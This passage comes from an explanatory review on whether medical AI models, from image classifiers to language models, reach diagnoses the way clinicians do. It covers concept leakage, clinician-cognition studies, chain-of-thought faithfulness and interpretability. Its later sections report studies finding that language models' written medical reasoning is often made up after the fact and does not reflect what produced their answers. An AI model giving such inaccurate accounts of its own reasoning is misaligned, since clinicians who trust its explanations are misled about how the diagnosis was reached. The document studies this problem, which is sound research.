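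The weakness is that concept scores are usually decimals, and a decimal can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose that 100 lesions all have an atypical network and half of them are melanomas. Surgeons have put ink beside 45 of the melanomas and 5 of the benign lesions. The image network scores the atypical network at 0.71 if there is ink and 0.70 if there isn't. Every score is well above 0.5, so the model correctly detects the concept in all 100 lesions. The second part then computes

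log-odds of melanoma = 1000 × (score − 0.705)

A score of 0.71 gives a melanoma probability of over 99%, and 0.70 gives less than 1%. The model classifies 90 of the 100 lesions correctly, even though the concept is present in all of them and so can't separate melanomas from benign lesions. For each lesion it flags, the model correctly reports an atypical network, but its answer was based on the ink. A correction can also cause errors. If a dermatologist confirms that the atypical network is present by setting its score to 1, every benign answer changes to melanoma.

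*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as a predicted concept carrying more information about the diagnosis than the true concept does. In the example, the true concept carries none, while the predicted score carries 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to determine the diagnosis.

A concept's score can also leak information about another concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses a synthetic task in which the answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. When the first concept is absent, the answer depends on the second, so a network can improve its predictions by giving the first a slightly higher score whenever the second is present.

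### How much leaks, and what stops it

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured task leakage in four designs, with one training run each. The standard bottleneck model scored 0.052. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic design scored 0.108. The fourth design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so there is little to make its concept scores leak. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the diagnosis comes from the concepts.

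In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose another measure and find that leakage depends strongly on the number of features and concepts. They validated the measure mainly on synthetic data, so their results don't yet show how much leakage occurs in medical models.

The simplest fix is to round each score to 0 or 1 before computing the diagnosis. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this approach, called a hard bottleneck, as ad hoc, and discusses the more general principle that a representation should keep all the information about its concept and nothing else. In the ink example, rounding would remove the leak, but accuracy would drop from 90% to 50% because the diagnosis can't be made from that one concept alone. The network could also still score a veil as present wherever there is ink, and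 the mistaken 1 would carry the shortcut into the diagnosis.

Some designs avoid the loss of accuracy by giving the second part extra information directly from the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leaky models can still respond to experts' corrections and give useful partial explanations. That is a reasonable case for using them, but if part of the diagnosis comes from information outside the named concepts, a list of familiar concepts doesn't show that the model decided as a clinician would.

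### A melanoma model trained on dermatologists' explanations

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 dermoscopic images of melanomas and harmless moles, choosing characteristics from a list and outlining where they saw them. The model learned to predict these characteristics, and it classified a lesion as melanoma if it detected at least two that indicate melanoma. Training also penalised poor overlap between the model's Grad-CAM heatmaps and the dermatologists' outlines, and this penalty had ten times the weight of the prediction error.

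Chanda and colleagues' model had a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network. Its heatmaps overlapped more with regions that clinicians marked in a later reader study (0.48 versus 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1). Its average attribution inside the lesion was 35.9 times that outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network. But they had trained only their own model to keep its heatmaps inside the outlines, so this last comparison doesn't justify their conclusion that the ordinary network "learned false associations significantly more often". Adding ink to the images and counting how many diagnoses change would test that claim directly.

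They tested faithfulness by randomising the highlighted pixels and measuring how much the output changed, and they report that their model maintained faithfulness. This helps to show that the highlighted regions affected the model's output, but not why they did.

The annotations also had problems. The dermatologists knew each diagnosis when they chose the characteristics. One option was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. This option is hard to choose confidently without knowing the diagnosis. One annotator chose it for most of the harmless moles, and it became the model's most common explanation for them. Many clinicians in the reader study disagreed with that explanation.

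That study included 116 clinicians. Adding explanations to the AI's diagnoses raised their trust in the system by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12%, but their accuracy hardly changed (72.3% to 73.2%). They also agreed with the system's wrong answers slightly more often (63% to 68%), though this difference could be due to chance.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit. Among 76 dermatologists, accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations. They all saw the images with the diagnosis alone first and with explanations at least two weeks later, so practice may account for some of the gain.

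The team also gave this newer model separate outputs for the diagnosis and the characteristics so that they could train it on images without annotations. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training data, but its diagnosis no longer has to follow from the characteristics. The two outputs share most of the network and may often agree for good reason, yet the model could list "grey patterns" beside a diagnosis it based on something else. The 2025 article reports no faithfulness test that would rule this out.

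The 2024 design makes clear how the listed characteristics lead to the diagnosis, because anyone can check whether the model detected two of them. It doesn't make clear how the model detects each characteristic, and a detector can respond mainly to other findings, as Rahman and colleagues' faulty veil control did. A developer would therefore have to test each concept score separately, for example by adding a veil to an image and checking that the veil score rises and the others don't change.

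## Do clinicians themselves reason from the features they name?

The dermatologists who annotated images for the 2024 melanoma model knew each diagnosis before they chose characteristics from the list. Their annotations show how dermatologists justify a diagnosis, which may not be how they reach one. A model could therefore match the annotations perfectly and still reach its diagnoses in a different way from the dermatologists.

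A model that "reasons like a clinician" could be matching the criteria in guidelines, what clinicians say they do, or what they actually do. Gumpfer and colleagues took their ECG regions from guidelines. Most imaging studies rely on experts' outlines, ratings or descriptions, which record what clinicians say. To find out what clinicians do, researchers have to change a case and see whether the clinician's decision changes, as they do when testing networks. The 2023 audit of skin-cancer classifiers came close to this test, because two dermatologists judged which of two altered photographs looked more like melanoma. But the photographs differed in several ways, so the judgments don't show which difference mattered.

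### How doctors reach a diagnosis

Modern research on diagnosis began with studies that Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka published in 1978. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) describes how researchers in the 1970s watched doctors and students think aloud while examining people trained to act as patients. Within minutes, the doctors had one or a few possible diagnoses and spent the rest of the encounter looking for information to confirm or refute them.

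Students also tested hypotheses, but their hypotheses were worse. Doctors who did well on one case didn't reliably do well on the next, even within a single specialty. Testing hypotheses is therefore a poor marker of expertise, and a model that did it would resemble a student as much as a specialist.

Some researchers doubted that the doctors were testing hypotheses at all. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of a dispute over how to teach medical students, quotes Christine McGuire's 1985 objection that a doctor is probably matching a pattern if a diagnosis "pops" into their head within moments of meeting the patient. By 2002, Elstein was criticizing his own theory.

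Later research looked at what experts know. Some researchers propose that doctors store diseases as illness scripts, which are mental scenarios of who gets a disease, what it does to the body and what signs and symptoms it causes. A script for pneumothorax might include a tall, thin young man with sudden chest pain and breathlessness. Others propose that doctors remember a typical case of each disease, or particular patients they have seen. Schmidt and Mamede report some evidence for several of these ideas and think that doctors probably use more than one. Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues are more confident. In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition* (2026), they call illness scripts and similar ideas empirically validated and base a framework for medical AI on them.

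In the two-process account, a doctor recognises a possible diagnosis through Type 1 thinking, which is fast, effortless and largely unconscious, and then tests it through Type 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. According to *Transforming clinical reasoning* (2026), experienced doctors rely most on recognition, which a few salient cues can trigger. A common objection is that the traits grouped under each type need not occur together. A doctor can apply a well-practised rule instantly and on purpose, or recognise a rare rash only after staring at it for a minute.

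If recognition is largely unconscious, doctors who think aloud can't report all of it. The features they name may have triggered the diagnosis, or the doctors may have looked for them afterwards to check it. The features are part of the reasoning in both cases, but this research suggests that a list of them may be incomplete.

### A half-second look at a mammogram

Radiologists often say that a mammogram looks wrong before they have found anything in it. *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) tested these hunches in 49 breast imaging specialists. Half of the 120 cases showed cancer, always as a subtle mass or distortion. The radiologists saw each image for half a second, followed by a blank outline of the breast. They clicked where they thought an abnormality was most likely to be, then rated on a scale from 0 to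 100 how normal the case looked.

The team measured performance by d′, the distance in standard deviations between a person's responses to abnormal and normal images. A d′ of 0 is chance, and the radiologists scored about 1. A reader with that score whose rates of misses and false alarms are equal is right 69% of the time. BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016), from one of the hospitals involved, reported that the radiologists identified abnormal mammograms about 75% of the time. At a d′ of 1, a reader who does that also flags about 37% of normal mammograms as abnormal.

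The radiologists could not tell where the cancer was. When they saw both breasts of the same woman, 21% of their clicks landed in the right region, which was not significantly better than the 18% expected by chance. In another experiment, they saw one breast at a time. They could distinguish healthy women's breasts from the normal breasts of women who had cancer in the other breast, though less well than when the image contained the cancer.

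The team then showed the radiologists small patches, each covering about an eighth of a breast. On patches without a lesion, from either breast of a woman with cancer, they scored a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40, or about 57% correct. If the patches are independent, d′ grows with the square root of their number, so eight would give about 0.9 to 1.1. The radiologists could therefore have reached their whole-breast score by pooling weak signals from across the breast.

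The signal seems to lie in fine texture, because radiologists did about as well when the team removed the coarse structure of the images, and much worse when it removed the fine detail. Breast density, which is linked to cancer risk, would be the most obvious explanation, but other radiologists' density ratings were almost uncorrelated with the half-second ratings, and for the small patches, density did not distinguish women with cancer from healthy women.

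Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) also report, in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, that radiologists could sense an abnormality in mammograms taken before any overt sign of cancer appeared. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021), radiologists again beat chance and outperformed untrained observers, but the signal was weak.

These experiments show that experts can use information they can't point to. They don't show how much it affects a normal reading, when a radiologist has time to find the lesion, and Evans and colleagues stress that nobody should diagnose from a glimpse. Still, the results complicate scoring heatmaps by their overlap with a radiologist's outline. A network that relied on the texture of the healthy breast would score zero, although it might be using the same signal that gave the radiologist a hunch.

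### Cues that doctors name but hardly use

Doctors can also name cues that have little effect on their decisions. Psychologists test for this with judgment analysis. A doctor judges many cases, and the psychologists use regression to estimate how much each cue affected the judgments. They then compare these estimates with the weight the doctor claims to give each cue.

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), Evans, Harries and colleagues asked 35 British general practitioners (GPs) how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol. Each patient was described by 13 cues, and the doctors afterwards rated the importance of each cue from 0 to 10. The table compares what 34 doctors said with the weights recovered from the 33 whose prescribing ratings were usable. A recovered weight of 1 would mean that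 the doctor relied on that cue alone.

| Cue | Said it made them more likely to prescribe | Significant weight in that direction | Median stated importance | Average recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Patient wants treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Hypertension | 27 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |
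| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |

Doctors usually did ignore the cues they said they ignored, but their reports of which cues they used were unreliable. The team suggests that doctors knew these risk factors mattered but found it too hard to weigh so many at once.

The counts of significant weights probably exaggerate the gap. With 130 cases, if the cues explained half of the variation in a doctor's ratings, a weight would have to exceed about 0.13 to be significant. Some doctors may therefore have given family history a small weight that the test missed. The averages are more convincing, because doctors gave diabetes and family history the same median importance, yet diabetes had two and a half times the effect.

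There is similar evidence about how doctors assess disease. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues (1986), in *Inability of rheumatologists to describe their true policies for assessing rheumatoid arthritis*, asked 89 rheumatologists how much importance they attached to various clinical and laboratory findings. The stated weights accounted for only 39% of the variation in the same doctors' judgments of patients described on paper. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. II. Judging 'current disease activity'* (1983), the team had used regression to estimate the weights behind two rheumatologists' judgments, and models with just three variables explained over 94% of the variation. Comparing the two percentages directly would be unfair to the doctors, because the regression weights were fitted to the judgments. But the estimated weights also differed markedly from the two doctors'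 own accounts.

*Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a plan for a study of treatment decisions, notes that weights recovered by regression can predict a doctor's judgments without showing what the doctor was thinking. For example, a GP might prescribe whenever cholesterol is above 7.5, except to smokers. A regression would summarise this rule as a positive weight for cholesterol and a negative weight for smoking.

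Still, the GP study is better evidence of what doctors used than most heatmaps are of what a network used. The researchers generated the cues to be nearly independent, which makes the 130 cases a set of interventions. The experiment showed things about the doctors that few of them would have learned from introspection.

### Which clinician should the model match?

Doctors also differ from one another. Kirwan, Chaput De Saintonge and colleagues found in *Clinical judgement analysis* that rheumatologists share no single policy for judging whether a patient's arthritis has changed. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV Rheumatologists' assessments of disease remain stable*, Kirwan and Currey had seven rheumatologists judge the same 50 paper patients a year apart. The two sets of judgments correlated at 0.70, compared with 0.76 for repeated judgments on the same occasion, so the doctors'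 policies had hardly changed and the differences between doctors are not just noise.

The GPs even disagreed about the direction of some effects. Nineteen said they were less likely to prescribe to smokers, and 11 said they were more likely to. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, which is a reason to treat, but some doctors thought the drug would be wasted on smokers or withheld it to make them quit. A model could count smoking for or against prescribing and match some of these doctors either way.

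The same doctor may also weigh cues differently depending on the question. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Irish GPs gave more weight to biomedical signs when judging how severe a patient's back pain was, and more to motivation and self-esteem when judging the risk of future disability.

Comparing an AI's explanation with a guideline would avoid having to choose which doctor to compare it with, but doctors can depart far from guidelines in practice. *The prevalence and types of discordance between physician perception and objective data* surveyed American rheumatologists and found that over half used their own perception to decide whether a patient was in remission. In nearly a third of patients, their assessment differed from standardised measures. Danish GPs interviewed for *Facilitators and barriers in diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis as described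 by general practitioners* said they rarely saw a patient who looked like the textbook case.

Radiologists don't always agree on what a heatmap highlights. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) showed 36 radiologists single slices from 20 lung CT scans, with occlusion maps of the areas that mattered to a cancer classifier. The radiologists drew boxes around the relevant areas and described them in their own words. The boxes covered 41 distinct areas, and the radiologists agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only five (12%).

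Full agreement is a strict standard when each area has about 25 annotations. If 25 readers each chose the usual label 92% of the time, they would all choose it in only about 12% of areas. But the readers actually disagreed more than in this example, with average agreement between 50% and 72% for different groups of cases. The study's design may explain some of this disagreement, because radiologists normally scroll through neighbouring slices to tell a round nodule from a vessel seen end-on. The study's readers also knew the classifier's answer, which may have influenced their choice of words.

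The study measured agreement on what an area is, not on which areas matter. The radiologists' outlines in CheXlocalize are better evidence of agreement on which areas matter, and they overlapped only partly. The CT result also shows that two radiologists can approve the same heatmap for incompatible reasons, one because it highlights a nodule and the other because it highlights a vessel near the place they would have checked. An overlap score would count both as agreement.

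### Why gaze is a poor substitute

Eye tracking records where a radiologist looks, without relying on what the radiologist says. Researchers can turn the time spent on each area into a map and compare it with a network's heatmap. The two maps measure different things, even though both show locations in the same image.

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so a radiologist has to look directly at each place that needs checking, whereas a network receives the whole image at once. Time spent looking also depends on how hard something is to interpret. A radiologist might recognise a large tumour in half a second, then spend five seconds deciding that a faint shadow is a harmless vessel. The shadow would get ten times as much gaze, although the tumour determined the diagnosis. If a network also relied on the tumour, a heatmap that correctly showed this would match the radiologist's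 gaze poorly.

Gaze data can also miss information that a radiologist uses. In the half-second experiments, the radiologists had time to look at perhaps two places, but the signal was spread across the breast and they couldn't locate the lesion. An eye tracker would have recorded two points that explained little about their ratings. A gaze map, like a heatmap, shows a place but not which of its properties mattered, so the two maps can match even if the radiologist and the network use different cues there.

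### Blurring mammograms for radiologists and networks

A fairer comparison is to change the images in the same way for clinicians and the AI, and record how their answers change. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) did this by blurring mammograms, which removes fine detail. Ten radiologists read 720 exams, each blurred at one of nine levels from none to severe, and said whether each breast contained cancer. Five copies of a network, trained on unblurred images, judged every exam at every level.

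Makino and colleagues analysed two kinds of cancer separately. Blurring made both the radiologists and the networks perform worse on microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium that show up as white dots. For soft-tissue lesions, such as masses and distortions, blurring made the networks less confident and less accurate but had almost no effect on the radiologists. This difference disappeared when they pooled the two kinds. They conclude that radiologists and networks use different features to detect soft-tissue lesions.

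The evidence for "almost no effect" is thin. The exams contained only 30 malignant soft-tissue cases, and each radiologist saw each case at a single level of blur, so the ten radiologists produced about 33 readings of such cases per level. The study relied on a statistical model to estimate the rest, and it could easily have missed a modest loss of accuracy.

The networks may also have struggled partly because they had never seen a blurred mammogram. Networks that the team trained on blurred images separated malignant from other soft-tissue cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp ones. Makino and colleagues accept that unfamiliarity was the main cause. The original networks' answers did depend on fine detail, but those networks could have learned to manage without it. Radiologists can't restart their training on blurred images, so they can't be tested in an equivalent way.

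In a second experiment, seven radiologists each marked the most suspicious regions, up to three per image, in 120 exams. The team then blurred only the inside or only the outside of these regions and tested the networks again. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring the outside reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring the inside reduced it less. The networks depended on fine detail across the breast, mostly outside the marked regions.

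The marks record what radiologists say is suspicious, which may not be everything they use, so the apparent mismatch with the networks may not be real. In half-second viewings tested by Evans and colleagues, radiologists also picked up a signal from fine detail outside the lesion, and the networks may have been using something similar. In full readings of blurred images, radiologists did about as well without that detail, which is evidence against their using it. But they may still use it when it is available, just as a network that recognises fluid from any four visible patches gives the same answer when one is covered. Showing radiologists mammograms for half a second with only the marked regions blurred, and then with only the rest blurred, would test whether they and the networks depend on the same tissue.

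## What would show that a model follows the same steps as a clinician?

Radiologists and networks could depend on the same tissue in a mammogram and still process it differently. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr described information-processing systems at three levels: what the system computes and why, which steps it takes, and which physical parts carry them out. A brain and a computer chip have different parts, so the claim that a model reasons like a clinician has to be about the steps.

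The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn later called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same steps to produce it. A model can use the same findings as a clinician without being even weakly equivalent to one. The model trained on pneumonia records used asthma to predict risk, as doctors did, but it lowered the predicted risk where they would have raised it.

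### Two ways to reach the same diagnosis

Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Suppose two doctors diagnose it from three yes/no findings: high blood pressure, protein in the urine and disturbed vision. (The real criteria are longer.)

One doctor adds up points, 2 for high blood pressure and 1 for each of the other findings, and diagnoses pre-eclampsia at 3 or more. The other doctor forms a hypothesis and tests it. She measures the blood pressure and stops if it is normal. If it is high, she suspects pre-eclampsia and tests the urine for protein. If she finds none, she asks about vision. She makes the diagnosis if either finding is present.

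Both doctors diagnose exactly those patients who have high blood pressure and at least one other finding, so they agree on all eight possible combinations of findings. No explanation method that uses only inputs and outputs can tell them apart. For example, for a patient with all three findings, compared with a patient who has none, blood pressure has a Shapley value of 2/3 and the other two findings have 1/6 each for both doctors.

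The doctors do reach their answers differently. The one who tests a hypothesis never orders a urine test for a patient with normal blood pressure, and she takes longer when the urine test is negative. Pylyshyn treated such differences in timing as evidence about the steps people use. Timing is less useful for studying a standard image network, because the network does the same number of calculations for every image. Researchers have to examine its internal state instead.

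### The smallest set of findings that settles the answer

An abductive explanation is a set of a patient's findings that guarantees the model's answer. Any patient with the same values on those findings gets the same answer, whatever their other findings, and removing any finding from the set breaks the guarantee. A patient with all three signs of pre-eclampsia has two abductive explanations: high blood pressure with protein in the urine, and high blood pressure with disturbed vision. This is a stronger statement than a Shapley value because it identifies exactly which findings are enough for the diagnosis. But both doctors have the same two explanations, so the method compares their answers rather than the steps they take to reach them.

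In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) use abductive explanations to compare models with clinicians. They start from critical symptoms, combinations of findings that clinicians accept as enough for a positive diagnosis. If a patient has such a combination, the model's diagnosis counts as aligned only if it is positive and every abductive explanation for it contains the whole combination.

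This standard is too strict. Suppose the critical combination is high blood pressure with protein in the urine. If a patient also has disturbed vision, one abductive explanation for the diagnosis leaves out the protein, so the diagnosis would count as misaligned even if the model copied one of the two doctors exactly. Sonna and Grastien recognize this problem and propose a relaxed version, in which one explanation containing the critical combination is enough.

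They tested the strict version on simple classifiers trained on public data about breast tumours and heart disease. The classifiers got every critical case right, but even the best one on the breast data was aligned in only about 14% of critical cases, while the worst on the heart data was aligned in about 86%.

These percentages are weak evidence of agreement with clinicians, because no clinician supplied the critical symptoms. Sonna and Grastien searched the training data for combinations that occurred only in positive cases. For breast tumours, they found a combination of few indentations in the outline of the cell nuclei and a low texture score, which they describe as sufficient for diagnosing cancer. But smooth outlines usually suggest that a tumour is benign. The labels appear to be reversed, because the paper counts 357 of the 569 tumours as positive, and 357 is the number of benign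 tumours in this well-known dataset. The method could still be useful if clinicians supplied the combinations. It suits models like these, which had at most 13 yes/no inputs, better than a network that takes an X-ray's pixels as input.

### Does a good rationale rule out pattern matching?

Language models seem to make the comparison easier, because they can write out their reasons. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the records of 300 patients from a public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists had agreed on a diagnosis for each patient. Each model gave a diagnosis and a rationale, which were each scored from 1 to 5.

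The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, and they never differed by 3 points or more. Bassett and colleagues say that whether the models reason like physicians is beyond the scope of their study, but they conclude that the close link between the scores "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

A correlation between the two scores doesn't show that a model follows the same steps as a clinician, because a pattern matcher could produce the same correlation. Suppose a model recognises diseases by their resemblance to cases in its training data, then writes a textbook justification for the disease it has already chosen. It gets 60 of 100 cases right. In those cases, the justification fits the correct disease, and both scores are 5. In the other 40, the model justifies the wrong disease, and both scores are 1. The correlation is perfect, although the justification had no effect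 on any diagnosis.

The study's scoring method makes a high correlation even more likely. A jury of three language models scored both the diagnoses and the rationales. The jury had the tested model's output and the specialists' diagnosis, but not the patient's notes or the specialists' reasoning, so it couldn't check whether a rationale described the patient correctly, only whether it supported the right disease. That is almost the same as checking whether the diagnosis was right.

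A mistake in the same study gives better evidence about what the models used. The team first supplied the radiologists' written reports as images too small to read. When they replaced these with readable copies, the combined score for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 2.90 to 3.28, and five of the other six models compared also improved. This change to one input shows that most of these models depended on the text of the reports. But a radiologist's report often names the likely disease, so the models may partly have been repeating the radiologist's diagnosis.

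### Deleting steps from the written reasoning

Researchers can test whether a rationale affects the answer by changing the rationale. Many language models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of three commercial models on medical tasks, describes the test as removing something the written reasoning mentions and seeing whether the prediction changes.

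*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a test in which Afolabi and colleagues deleted single steps from the reasoning on multiple-choice medical questions. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the prediction, and they improved it about as often as they harmed it.

The 10% probably understates how much the reasoning matters, because if two steps both mention the high blood pressure, deleting either one may change nothing. The balance between improved and worsened answers is stronger evidence against the idea that sound reasoning in the steps led to the answer, since deleting such steps should usually make the answers worse.

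*Walk the Talk?* (2025) instead estimates how much each patient detail in a question affects the model's answer, then compares this with how often the model's explanations mention that detail. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match. On medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, with a wide margin of error (0.18 to 0.77). On one example question, GPT-4o scored 0.13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.27. One of these two models rarely mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, though this was among the details that most affected its answer. All three models are now old, and one question is a small sample.

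Asking a model the same question several times, or asking several models, doesn't show whether their explanations match how they reached their answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 medical exam questions and found that models can answer consistently and agree with each other even when their reasoning is made up afterwards.

These findings show that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable record of what produced its answer, but they don't prove that the model reasons badly. Doctors' accounts of their own decisions have a similar weakness, as the study of British GPs found. Models can often solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, so the text sometimes contributes to the answer. But a rationale that a clinician would approve of is weak evidence that the model followed the steps it describes.

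### A diagnosis the prompt never mentioned

Researchers can also look for the steps inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave the model the case of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence, which the model had to complete by naming the symptom to ask about if they could ask about only one more.

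The model's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, which the prompt didn't mention. The model might have identified the disease and then recalled its other signs. Or it might have gone straight from words such as "gestation" and "BP" to "visual disturbances", because they often appear together in medical text.

A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. The team trained a second network to reproduce much of the model's computation with 30 million replacement units, called features. Few features are active at once, and many respond to one recognisable concept. Software then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows.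 The team dropped the minor contributions and grouped related features by hand.

In the graph, features for the pregnancy, the blood pressure and the other findings activated a group of features for pre-eclampsia, which then activated features for visual problems and protein in the urine. Features for diseases of the gallbladder and bile ducts, a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were also active.

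The graph describes the replacement network, so the team tested it by intervening on Claude itself. They suppressed the pre-eclampsia features and ran the prompt again. The features for other signs of pre-eclampsia became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to "decreased appetite", a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This suggests that the suppression didn't simply damage the model, since a damaged model would more likely give an irrelevant answer than a sensible question about the rival diagnosis.

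This is much better evidence about the model's steps than a heatmap or a rationale. It shows that, for this prompt, the model represented a diagnosis it hadn't been given and used it to choose a question. In that respect it resembled the doctor who forms a hypothesis.

Other parts of the process may have been closer to adding up points. The pregnancy features contributed most to the pre-eclampsia features, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings, which is consistent with a weighted sum. It is also unclear whether the model asked about vision because the answer would help separate pre-eclampsia from gallbladder disease, as a good clinician would, or merely because it recalled a typical sign of the leading diagnosis.

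Lindsey and colleagues raise this doubt about another case, that of a tired and breathless man with swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, which helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. They couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had considered how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

### What later studies of medical models found

One case shows that a language model can work this way, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes. The pre-eclampsia patient was a textbook case. They found that the model generally seemed to use many heuristics in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. The model dates from October 2024, and newer models may work differently.

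Later findings are more mixed. *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, by Tan, Xue and colleagues, includes attribution graphs for Gemma2-2b, a small open model. Given a description of a patient with diabetes, the model made the right diagnosis mainly through direct links from symptoms to disease. Longer chains through intermediate medical concepts were active at the same time, and some of those were wrong.

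After further training on medical data, the model activated more of the features the team had labelled "correct reasoning" and fewer of those labelled "wrong reasoning". The team assigned these labels by hand, using graphs from only ten examples. Accuracy on a diagnosis benchmark rose from 50.8% to 52.3%, so whatever changed inside the model did little to improve its answers.

Experienced doctors rely heavily on recognition, so a model that goes straight from symptoms to diabetes may resemble a specialist more than a model that works through every intermediate concept. Tan and colleagues call such direct links pattern matching and contrast them with reasoning, but whether a direct link counts for or against the model depends on which clinician the model is supposed to match.

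Research on larger models has been less detailed. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* examined five models and found that Llama 3.3-70B processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. That shows roughly where the processing happens, but not what steps the model follows.

### A formal test for shared steps

Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm, including its intermediate results, and proposes which part of the network's internal state holds each result. If the network follows the algorithm, both should respond to interventions in the same way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory, describes this as having the same counterfactual behaviour.

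The usual intervention copies an intermediate result from one case to another. Suppose a network diagnoses pre-eclampsia from the three findings, and a researcher wants to know whether it works like the doctor who tests a hypothesis. Patient A has only high blood pressure. Patient B has normal blood pressure, protein in the urine and disturbed vision. Both patients have 2 points, and the correct answer for both is "no".

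The researcher runs the network on patient A and copies the part that supposedly holds "pre-eclampsia suspected" into the run for patient B. A doctor who suspected pre-eclampsia in patient B would test the urine, find protein and make the diagnosis, so if the network follows the same steps, its answer should change to "yes". If the network stores only a running total of points, that total is 2 for both patients, so the copy changes nothing and the answer stays "no".

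Researchers repeat this for many pairs of cases and report how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The test can distinguish two algorithms only if their intermediate results differ. A network that added up points but stored the blood-pressure points separately would also pass, because those points would act like the doctor's suspicion.

### When the map does the work

Real networks usually spread an intermediate result over many units, so researchers use software to fit a map between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. Most studies allow only linear maps, which are roughly weighted sums of the activity, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

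Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without a limit on how powerful the map can be, and under fairly weak assumptions, some map will match any given network to any given algorithm. One assumption is that the network's internal state still contains all the information in the input. A powerful enough map can then recover the input from that state, compute what the algorithm would do, and write back a state that produces the required answer. Because the map carries out the algorithm, the network can pass the test without following the same steps.

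They also showed this in practice with language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Using flexible maps, they matched these models with 100% accuracy to an algorithm for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to..." with the right name. A heatmap that highlights the lesion when the network is untrained has the same problem.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but there is growing evidence that networks store some concepts in non-linear form, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. In their experiments, though, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. A researcher who claims that a medical model follows a clinician's steps could therefore run the same analysis on an untrained copy as a control, and report how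 much simpler the map for the trained model is.

A second difficulty is that a network can match more than one algorithm, as Méloux and colleagues demonstrate in work cited by Sutter and colleagues. A network that passes the test for hypothesis testing could also pass the test for some other procedure.

### Several circuits for one task

The question assumes that a model follows one set of steps for a task. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that language models usually don't. It calls them polyphonic because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer.

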